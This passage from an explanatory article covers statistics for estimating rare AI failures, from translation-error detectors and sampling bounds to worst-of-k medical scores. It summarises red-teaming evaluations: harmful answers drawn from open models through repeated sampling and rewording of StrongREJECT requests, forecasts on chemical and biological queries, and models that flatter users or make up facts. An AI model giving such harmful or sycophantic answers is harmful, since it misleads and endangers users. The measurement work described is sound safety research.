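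Chopra and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of WMT 2021 to noisy labels. Their evidence is that when GPT-4o rated the translations for severity, obviousness and other properties, its ratings were less consistent with one another than its ratings of their own dataset. This is weak evidence about the human labels, because the inconsistency could come from GPT-4o. The same researchers describe WMT 2021 in one paper as having many obvious errors and few subtle ones, and in another as having subtler changes of meaning than WMT 2022. A better test would be to have new translators judge the pairs where the models' predictions differ from the labels.

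Training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another would also help. Chopra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning transfers across benchmarks, but their training data included examples from all three. The comparison between WMT's two contests suggests that fine-tuning would help much less with unfamiliar errors.

For checking a real translation system, 0.51 is therefore more relevant than 0.92 or 0.97. It may be too low if many of the labels are wrong. But today's translation systems make fewer mistakes than those of 2021, and the mistakes are more fluent, which could make them harder to find.

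### Detectors that run on a laptop

A hospital may not want to send patients' records to an outside company, so detectors that run on its own computers would be useful. *How Small Can You Go?* tested five models with fewer than two billion parameters. The best, Qwen 3 1.7B, had an MCC of 0.39 on WMT 2021, 0.42 on WMT 2022 and 0.88 on SynCED-EnDe after fine-tuning. It took about 2.4 seconds per sentence on a laptop. Gemma 3 1B took a quarter of a second but was less accurate on all three datasets.

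The two smallest models missed most of the wrong names and numbers, so they would be a poor choice for checking doses. Gemma was more reliable on those but still missed some subtle reversals of sentiment and changes to safety advice.

Some of the reported figures can't be right. For example, Gemma's F1 on SynCED-EnDe is 0.98 for translations with errors and 0.81 for those without. With 500 of each, an F1 of 0.98 for the first group means Gemma made at most about 20 mistakes in total, so the second F1 should also be about 0.98. The general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures because it matches the results for larger models.

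### When one output in 500 has an error

Suppose that a service produces 100,000 translations and 0.2 per cent of them contain a critical error. A detector with 80 per cent recall and 2 per cent false alarms would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical error | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No critical error | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
| Total | 2,156 | 97,844 | 100,000 |

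Only 160 of the 2,156 flags are right, or about 7 per cent. If p is the share of outputs with a critical error, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

On a balanced dataset such as SynCED-EnDe, the same detector would be right in 98 per cent of its flags. The detector is equally good in ordinary use, but sound translations outnumber faulty ones there by 499 to 1, so a larger share of its flags are false alarms. For half of the flags to be right there, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.16 per cent.

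The assumed detector is also much better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was on WMT 2021. With 65 per cent recall and a 15 per cent false-alarm rate, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

### Blocking outputs or sending them to a reviewer

Whether 7 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged translation. If the service blocks it, 160 people are spared a critical error and 1,996 lose a translation that was fine. Blocking is worthwhile if a critical error does at least 12.5 times as much harm as a missing translation. A reversed medical instruction easily meets that threshold if a human translator can step in quickly, but it may not if blocking leaves the patient with no instructions at all.

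The same detector looks much better if a person reviews each flagged translation. Without the detector, a reviewer would have to read an average of 500 translations to find one critical error. With it, the average falls to 13 or 14. The reviewer reads about 2 per cent of the output and could catch at most 80 per cent of the critical errors. In practice the share would be lower, because even experts overlook severe errors, and someone who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may read the next flagged translation carelessly.

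Blocking and review call for different settings. The longer prompts in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* told models to answer NOT when uncertain. This suits blocking, where false alarms do more harm, but for review an operator would probably prefer the opposite instruction. A detector that gives a score lets the operator choose a cut-off. WMT's 2022 test fixed the cut-off for participants by flagging as many translations in each test set as there were real errors, a number that the operator of a live service doesn't know.

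Blocking or correcting every flagged error would reduce the critical error rate from 0.2 to about 0.04 per cent, but would still leave the 40 critical errors that the detector misses in every 100,000 translations.

### Estimating the error rate from flags

An evaluator might also use a detector to estimate how often a system makes critical errors. In the example, the detector flags 2.156 per cent of outputs, nearly eleven times the true rate. If the evaluator knows the recall and the false alarm rate, there is a simple correction. The flagged share g consists of real errors and false alarms:

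g = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the estimate

p = (g − f) / (r − f)

Here it is (2.156 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the method assumes the judge is better than guessing, meaning r is greater than f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends also reporting a confidence interval, since evaluators have to estimate both rates from a human-labelled sample.

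That interval can be very wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator. For rare errors, it is unstable even with a good detector. Nearly all of the flags are false alarms, so g and f are almost equal, and a slight mistake in f changes the answer completely:

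| Measured false alarm rate (%) | Corrected error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | −0.06 |

Mistakes of this size are normal. If the evaluator measures the false alarm rate on 1,000 sound translations, its standard error is 0.44 percentage points, which makes the standard error of the corrected rate about 0.57 points, nearly three times the rate itself. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 0.05 points would take about 128,000 sound translations that people had checked. Without a detector, the evaluator could reach the same precision by having people check a random sample of about 8,000 outputs.

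The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. The researchers measured their classifier's false alarm rate on 94 pairs, and it got three wrong. That rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which may be tolerable when similar points are common but is nine times the critical error rate in the example.

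They also had to assume that the classifier would have the same error rates on new kinds of data, an assumption they call plausible but untested. For critical errors, it looks doubtful if recall was measured on inserted errors. If a detector finds 80 per cent of inserted errors but only 40 per cent of natural ones, the corrected rate in the example will be 0.1 per cent instead of 0.2, even if the false alarm rate is estimated perfectly.

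A detector that almost never flags anything can be misleading too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language model used to check the conversations of AI agents handling transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge gives no information about the true failure rate unless people independently check some of the conversations.

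Another method, PPI++, starts from the error rate in a random sample checked by people, then adjusts it if the detector flags a higher or lower share of outputs in the full data than in that sample. The adjustment is larger when the detector's answers match the human labels more closely, so a useless detector has almost no effect. But a detector can save little work when errors are this rare. With unlimited unlabelled data, it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the MCC. The MCC in the example is 0.24, so the evaluator would need only about 6 per cent fewer human checks.

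A detector is more useful if people check the translations it flags, because the evaluator then doesn't have to estimate the false alarm rate. People would still need to check a sample of the translations it passed to estimate how many errors it missed.

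## How many outputs must be checked

People can measure a critical error rate without a detector by checking a random sample of outputs, but the sample has to be large. If they check 3,000 translations and find no critical errors, the true rate could still be about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 errors in every million translations.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose that a share p of a system's outputs contain a critical error. If errors occur independently, a random sample of n outputs contains none with probability

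(1 − p)^n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the probability that a language model that sometimes produces harmful answers will produce none when tested on public sets of prompts designed to detect them. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73 per cent chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, one of these sets.

To find an upper bound on p, an evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance:

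(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors call this the rule of three, and it is accurate enough for samples of more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

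The bound has 95 per cent confidence because any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. It is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such a side effect look more common than it is. But a rate near the bound is still possible. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) point out that three events could easily occur among the next n patients after none among the first n.

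If the sample does contain errors, the evaluator can use the exact method of Clopper and Pearson. For one error, the upper bound is the rate at which a sample would have a 5 per cent chance of containing one error or none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For large samples, the solution is about 4.7/n. The same method gives 6.3/n for two errors.

| Critical errors found | Upper bound | 300 outputs (%) | 3,000 outputs (%) | 30,000 outputs (%) |
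|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.021 |

These are one-sided bounds. Some software instead reports a two-sided interval, which for a clean test runs from zero to 3.7/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that getting a lower limit above zero takes an enormous number of samples when failures are rare.

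### Comparing two systems

Showing that one system makes fewer critical errors than another takes many more outputs. If the systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of outputs needed from each is about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, n is about 23,500, and reviewers would expect to find 47 errors from one system and 23 or 24 from the other. For rates of 2 and 1 per cent, n is about 2,300.

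Having both systems translate the same texts reduces the number of texts needed if the systems tend to fail on the same ones. If half of the better system's errors occur in texts that the other system also gets wrong, about 15,700 texts are enough.

Ordinary test sets are far smaller. In the WMT25 evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues collected between 326 and 450 human ratings per system, depending on the language pair. Each segment got two ratings, so these cover at most about 225 segments. Even if none of those 225 had contained a critical error, the upper bound on the critical error rate would have been 1.3 per cent. WMT's 2023 data are larger, with 1,177 annotated segments for Chinese into English and 460 for English into German (Garland and Berger, 2026, *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*).

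Suppose two systems translate 1,177 segments each, and their true critical error rates are 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. On average, they will make 1.2 and 2.4 critical errors. If errors occur independently, the worse system will make more of them in only 64 per cent of such tests. The systems will tie in 19 per cent, and the worse one will make fewer in 18 per cent. Even an evaluator who found every error and weighted it correctly would often choose the wrong system.

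### Errors that cluster or go unnoticed

Because errors tend to cluster within documents, a sample of sentences is less informative than its size suggests. If each document has m sentences and the correlation between errors within a document is ρ, then n sentences provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 3,000 sentences from 100 leaflets and a correlation of 0.1, this is 769 sentences. The upper bound for a clean test rises from 0.10 to 0.39 per cent.

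A test that finds no critical errors gives no information about ρ, because every sentence has the same result. It is safer to count leaflets instead of sentences. If none of the 100 leaflets contains a critical error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the share of leaflets that do, whatever the correlation between their sentences.

Some test sets come from very few documents. The 307 segments that Kim and colleagues used for English into Korean came from 23 documents. In WMT25, all 85 literary segments in English came from the first two chapters of one amateur story. If the story contains no dates or doses, reading more of it won't show how a system handles them. When Freitag and colleagues kept the number of ratings at 900 but took at most three consecutive sentences from each document, system scores became more accurate because the ratings covered more documents. But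 annotators who see such short excerpts might miss errors that depend on distant context.

Reviewers who overlook errors also make the bound too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a study that found none. If reviewers notice a share q of critical errors, they find errors in a share p × q of outputs, so the upper bound for a clean test becomes

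3 / (q × n)

In the English-to-Russian tests by Popov and colleagues, an expert marked about 65 per cent of the errors that another expert called severe, and WMT's annotators marked 27 per cent. At those rates, finding no severe errors in 3,000 outputs gives an upper bound on the severe error rate of 0.15 per cent for the expert and 0.37 per cent for the annotators. The corrections for clustering and missed errors multiply, so if the expert found none in the 100 leaflets above, the upper bound would be 0.6 per cent of sentences, six times the rule-of-three bound for 3,000 outputs.

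The evaluator also has to estimate q, for example by planting known errors among the outputs. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors (80 per cent), their true recall could be as low as about 68 per cent, so 68 is the safer estimate. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, in which case even 68 would be too high.

Recall may differ between kinds of error, because a reviewer can check a number faster than a complicated negation. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* handles a similar problem with AI judges by estimating their recall and false alarm rate separately for each group of outputs, then combining the corrected failure rates, weighted by group size. Evaluators could do the same for human reviewers.

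### Checking more of the high-stakes outputs

A random sample contains few of the sentences where an error would do the most harm. If 10 per cent of a hospital's sentences contain a dose, a negation or a deadline, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 300 of them. Finding no errors among those 300 would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the error rate for this group.

The hospital could instead use stratified sampling, taking separate random samples of 1,500 sentences with these features and 1,500 without. Software can sort the sentences by looking for numbers, dates and negative words in the source text, not the translation, because a lost "not" would put a sentence in the wrong group. If the reviewers find no errors, the upper bound for high-stakes sentences falls to 0.2 per cent.

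To get the overall rate, the hospital has to weight each group by its share of real use:

p = W₁ × p₁ + W₂ × p₂

W₁ and W₂ are the shares, here 0.1 and 0.9, and p₁ and p₂ are the error rates. The estimate for high-stakes sentences becomes more precise, but the overall estimate becomes less precise. If neither sample contains an error, the overall upper bound is three times the larger of W₁/n₁ and W₂/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. Here the bound is 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent for a simple random sample of 3,000. Most hospitals would probably accept the higher bound, since errors in the remaining sentences are less likely to hurt anyone.

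*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. Metzger ranked the 46,479 translations by a risk score, which was higher for unusual passages and for translations that differed from those of the other models. The sample of 3,000 included the 500 highest-risk translations and 500 from each of five lower-risk groups. A panel of three AI judges found major errors in 6.9 per cent of the sample. After weighting each group by its size, Metzger estimated a rate of 2.9 per cent for the full collection.

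The true rate may be lower still, because the panel was strict. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked 500 of the 3,000 translations. The panel had found major errors in 117 of these, and Metzger agreed on 85 of them.

Checking only the highest-risk translations would have missed most of the major errors. The panel found major errors in 28 per cent of the 500 highest-risk translations, but in only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of translations from the lowest-risk 60 per cent of the collection. Because that group is so large, it contained about 37 per cent of all major errors, compared with 40 per cent in the highest-risk 20 per cent of the collection.

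### Checking more of what a detector flags

A detector can divide outputs into groups in the same way. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 translations and 200 critical errors, the detector flagged 2,156 translations, including 160 with critical errors, and passed the other 97,844. Suppose reviewers check all the flagged translations and a random 3,000 of the rest, and recognise every critical error they see. They would expect to find about one critical error among the 3,000.

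| Errors found among 3,000 passed translations | Estimated overall rate (%) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

For the middle row, the flagged translations contribute 160 errors in 100,000, or 0.16 per cent. The passed translations make up 97.8 per cent of the total. One error in 3,000 of these is a rate of 0.033 per cent, which adds 0.03 points. The upper bound on that rate is 0.16 per cent, which could add up to 0.15 points.

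All the uncertainty comes from the translations that the detector passed. A better detector would leave fewer errors among them, but the evaluator would still have to check some of them to show this. Even if the detector had missed no errors, reviewers would need to check more than 29,000 passed translations to bring this group's contribution to the bound below 0.01 points.

The detector still saves a lot of work. The reviewers check 5,156 translations in total, and the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.036 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of 0.062 points, and reducing it to 0.036 would require checking about 15,300 translations.

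This method doesn't require an accurate detector. A poor one saves less work but doesn't bias the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. The estimate is valid even if the confidence is badly calibrated, as long as people check a random sample within each group and weight the groups by size.

Detectors may save less work as translation systems improve. Garland and Berger measured how often a faulty segment got a worse score than a correct one. With MetricX-23, this happened 81 per cent of the time for the lowest-ranked of three Chinese–English systems, but 72 per cent for the highest-ranked.

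Reviewers can also check too few of the outputs that look safe. In theory, the estimate is most precise when each group's sample is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(p × (1 − p)) for an error rate p. In the example, reviewers would check only about 1,150 flagged translations and 4,000 passed ones. Passed translations get most of the reviews because there are so many of them, even though reviewers check a much larger share of the flagged ones.

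The evaluator has to guess these standard deviations beforehand, and bad guesses can make the estimate less accurate than simple random sampling would. Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* by estimating a system's average MQM score from part of a test set. For Chinese into English, simple random samples had an average error of 0.290 points. Grouping segments by their automatic scores and sampling each group in proportion to its size reduced this to 0.246. But when they grouped segments by document and used automatic scores to guess which documents varied most, the supposedly optimal allocation raised the error to 0.356.

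Adjusting the number of human reviews for each group of outputs often brings only modest savings for ordinary quality scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge predicts human ratings well for one group and poorly for another, and the adjustment reduces the total number of reviews by at most 12.9 per cent. The savings are larger for rare errors when a detector can gather most of them into a small group.

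### Which outputs the result covers

All these estimates and bounds apply only to the population that the evaluator sampled. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that turns English descriptions into SysML v2, a language for engineering models, and revises the output until it follows the language's rules. All 604 test cases succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5 per cent on the failure rate. The paper limits this bound to cases like those tested, with the same mixture of four AI models, rather than all English text a user might enter.

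WMT's test sets are not random samples of ordinary use. Its organisers selected difficult texts for several domains in 2025, and Lavie and colleagues explain that annotators saw only the half of the segments on which systems' translations differed most. These choices help to rank systems and probably make errors more common than in everyday text. But selecting segments by how much the translations differ could leave out sentences that nearly every system mistranslates in the same way.

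A hospital that wants to know its critical error rate has to sample its own translations. It needs a new sample after it changes the translation system or starts translating a different kind of document. If developers correct the errors that reviewers found and run the same texts again, a clean result shows only that the corrections worked on those texts.

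## Measuring the worst outputs and failures too rare to sample

An evaluator can average only a system's worst-scoring outputs instead of all its outputs. This gives rare failures much more weight, and it reverses the ranking of translation systems A and B, whose mean scores were 85 and 85.57. But it works only if the sample contains some failures. If a model fails once in a million answers, the evaluator has to make failures artificially more common and correct for that, or extrapolate from milder cases.

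### Quantiles and CVaR

A quantile is the score that a given share of outputs fall at or below. To find the 1 per cent quantile of 1,000 scores, an evaluator sorts them and takes the tenth lowest. System A scored 85 on every sentence, so all its quantiles are 85. System B scored 0 on five reversed instructions and 86 on everything else, so its tenth-lowest score is 86, and B still looks better. B's 0.5 per cent quantile, the fifth-lowest score, is 0. A quantile is a single score, so it doesn't show how bad the outputs below it are.

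Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of all the scores in the worst share. If s₁ is the lowest score, s₂ the next lowest and so on, and the worst share contains m outputs, then

CVaR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

For the worst 1 per cent of B's outputs, this is (5 × 0 + 5 × 86) / 10, or 43.

| Share of outputs averaged (%) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 0 |
| 1 | 85 | 43 |
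| 5 | 85 | 77.4 |
| 10 | 85 | 81.7 |
| 50 | 85 | 85.1 |
| 100 (the ordinary mean) | 85 | 85.6 |

B ranks above A only if the share is larger than 43 per cent. The evaluator should choose the share before seeing the results, because the size of the gap depends on it. The figure for B is also imprecise, since it comes from ten sentences. In another sample of 1,000 sentences, it would be 60 if there were three failures and 17 if there were eight.

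CVaR can't reveal an error that the metric barely penalises. In the tests by Kalogeros and colleagues, COMETKiwi deducted an average of 1.5 points for a wrong number. If B's five failures were wrong doses that scored 84.5 instead of 0, its worst 1 per cent would average 85.25, and B would rank above A again.

Real scores also vary for harmless reasons, which can push dangerous translations out of the worst group. If the scores of sound translations followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, a translation with a wrong number would have a 1.5 per cent chance of scoring as low as the worst 1 per cent of sound ones. For a changed negation, which lowered the score by 10.5 points, the chance would be 10 per cent. COMETKiwi's lowest-scoring outputs would mostly be clumsy or unusual translations.

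### The worst of several answers

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so they can answer the same question differently each time. For a worst-of-k score, an evaluator asks each question k times, keeps the lowest score and averages these minimums. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) used this method on 74 dental cases. With M questions, the formula is

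worst-of-k = (1/M) × Σ min(sⱼ₁, …, sⱼₖ), summed over every question j

The dental study collected ten answers to each case and drew k of them at random, which gave scores for every k from 1 to 10.

OpenAI included worst-of-k scores in HealthBench (2025), a test of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that it created with 262 doctors. GPT-4.1 grades the answers against the doctors' criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives mean scores of 0.60 for o3, a leading model at the time, and 0.32 for the older GPT-4o. When OpenAI asked each question 16 times, the worst score could be a third lower than the average, according to TechRound. For o3, a drop of a third would mean a worst-of-16 score of about 0.40.

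Such a drop can happen without any dangerous answers. The lowest of 16 values from a normal distribution averages 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. If o3's scores on the same question had a standard deviation of 0.11, ordinary variation alone would lower the score from 0.60 to 0.40. A worst-of-k score therefore measures how consistent a model is, and someone has to read the worst answers to find out whether they could hurt a patient.

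Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, collected ten answers to each of 60 medical cases from six models. The score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, was about a third lower for ten answers than for one. The scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for up to three answers but about 0.4 for ten.

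MedGPT did best, but its developer, Medlinker, employs some of the researchers. DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. Taking the lowest score also selects the grader's harshest mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of good answers, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will fail at least one in a set of ten good answers.

Newer results often omit worst-case scores. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional, a later version of the test. Each score is the mean of three runs, so a worst-of-three score could have been calculated from the same data.

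Developers can also look for conversations that get worse as the mean improves. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a round of training that raised a medical model's mean on HealthBench Professional from 0.503 to 0.601. The score fell by 0.252 on what the paper calls the degraded subset, and the developers undid the round. Some of that drop may be chance if they chose the subset because its scores had fallen, but the mean alone would not have shown any decline.

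Evaluators can also report an error rate for dangerous situations. A chart from OpenAI shows error rates on HealthBench's urgent cases of 20.6 per cent for GPT-4o, 3.4 per cent for o3 and 0.4 per cent for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. These rates show much more directly than a worst-of-k score that the newer models are safer in emergencies.

### Rare inputs and unlucky samples

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model fails on an ordinary input only once in many attempts. Google Translate reversed the meaning of tweets with an emphatic negative particle, which was a failure of the first kind.

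The two kinds can produce the same error rate. Suppose one version of system B always reverses the meaning of the same five sentences in 1,000, and another has a 0.5 per cent chance of reversing any sentence on each attempt. Both have an expected mean of 85.57. But if each version translates every sentence 16 times, the worst-of-16 score stays at 85.57 for the first and falls to 79.4 for the second. A worst-of-k score would therefore rank the first version above system A, even though that version never translates those five sentences correctly.

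Real models have both kinds of failure. *CARM* (2026) collected 16 answers per problem from versions of the model Qwen3.5-9B. One version was right 70.4 per cent of the time and, on average, got all 16 answers right for 44.4 per cent of problems. If every problem had been equally hard, that share would have been only 0.4 per cent. The model's errors are concentrated in certain problems, though it also gets many others wrong occasionally.

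Angell and colleagues measured how many failures a test misses when it collects only one answer per query. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without added tricks to get around a model's safeguards. They first collected one answer to each request by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful.

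| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer (%) | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

On many of these queries, Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts, so the chance of getting one from a single question is below 74 per cent. The 74 per cent figure matters more when a user keeps trying or when many people ask similar questions.

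The number of answers sampled per query also affects which model looks safer. With few answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 answers per query it had done so for more. Even if all 10,000 answers to a query are harmless, the rule of three implies that the model could still give a harmful answer up to 0.03 per cent of the time.

### Importance sampling

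Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 queries means generating more than three million answers per model. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from a second model, called the proposal, that is more prone to the failure, and then correcting for the difference between the two models.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model under test gives the answer y to a particular query, and let h(y) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The model's failure probability on this query is the total probability of all harmful answers:

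failure probability = Σ p(y) × h(y)

If the proposal gives the same answer with probability g(y), multiplying and dividing by g(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure probability = Σ g(y) × [p(y) / g(y)] × h(y)

This is the average value of h(y) × p(y) / g(y) when the answers come from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw k answers from the proposal and estimate the failure probability as

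(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / g(yᵢ)

The ratio p(y) / g(y) is the answer's weight. It is small for answers that the proposal gives much more often than the model under test. Suppose that there are only two possible harmful answers and the evaluator draws 500 answers from the proposal:

| Answer | Probability, model under test | Probability, proposal | Weight | Expected number in 500 | Number × weight |
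|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful answer | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 50 | 0.04 |
| Second harmful answer | 0.00002 | 0.4 | 0.00005 | 200 | 0.01 |
| Harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed | 250 | 0 |

Half of the proposal's answers are harmful, but their weights add up to 0.05. Dividing this sum by 500 gives 0.0001, the true failure probability of the model under test. The standard error is about 10 per cent of this value. Sampling directly from that model would take about 900,000 answers to reach the same precision.

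The saving is much smaller in practice because real models can give a vast number of answers with widely varying weights. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also used it to estimate how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to leading questions. Its advantage was largest when these failures were rarest.

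The proposal has to produce every harmful answer that the model under test might give, and often enough for each to appear in the sample. If the proposal in the example gave the first harmful answer with a probability of only 0.001, a sample of 500 would miss that answer 61 per cent of the time. The estimate would then typically be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, and nothing in the sample would reveal the problem. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues keep the proposal similar to the model under test and choose the version that should give the most stable estimates.

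They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, but when the probability of failure is one in 10,000, that many samples contain only one harmful answer on average. Some of their estimates are far smaller. One for Phi-4 is about five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The failure probability for one query is a poor guide to the probability for another, even if the two mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For Phi-4, one rewording raised the estimated failure probability from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Direct sampling supports the general pattern. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 queries, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5 per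 cent of the original queries and to 31 per cent of the rewordings with the highest estimated failure probabilities.

An evaluator who wants to know how a model will behave in use therefore has to estimate how failure probabilities vary across queries. If F(t) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

For example, if one query in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the next 1,000 queries will include at least one of them. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of the rewordings to make accurate predictions of this kind about the rest. However, they divided the rewordings at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests. Making such predictions for a new population of users would be harder.

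F(t) also can't describe queries more dangerous than any in the test. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use for floods and other rare extremes, offers a way to extrapolate to them. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, regardless of how ordinary values are distributed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n reaches. Their assumption implies that

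−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are constants. They estimate both constants by fitting a line to the ten test queries with the highest failure probabilities.

In practice, the exponent of the failure probability shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. These exponents give failure probabilities of 0.2 and 1.7 per cent. Even when all 1,000 queries in a test look safe, the results can therefore be used to predict that a larger number of users will find a query that fails fairly often.

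Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 50, or by a factor of 16 for the largest tests and 90,000 queries. This is a large error, but the probabilities span many orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries did worse, evidently because ordinary queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. It was typically wrong by a factor of more than 200 and underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

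The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether any query would have a failure probability above one half.

In all these experiments, the larger set had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues could not feasibly check a forecast for the billions of queries that people send in a day. Because a forecast depends on only ten queries, small errors also grow as it extends to more queries. If Q(100) in the example were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast would fall from 1.7 to 0.3 per cent for 100,000 queries and from 45 to 9 per cent for a billion.

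The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts remain after such changes.

### Estimating tails through an API

Importance sampling requires the probability that the model under test would give each answer, and Angell and colleagues' way of building a proposal also requires access to the model's internals. Outsiders usually have neither for commercial models and can only send prompts and read the answers through an API. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed RARETRAP, a method that needs only this API access.

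They used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. It approaches the rare event in stages:

1. The evaluator sends 1,000 random prompts and records the length of each answer.
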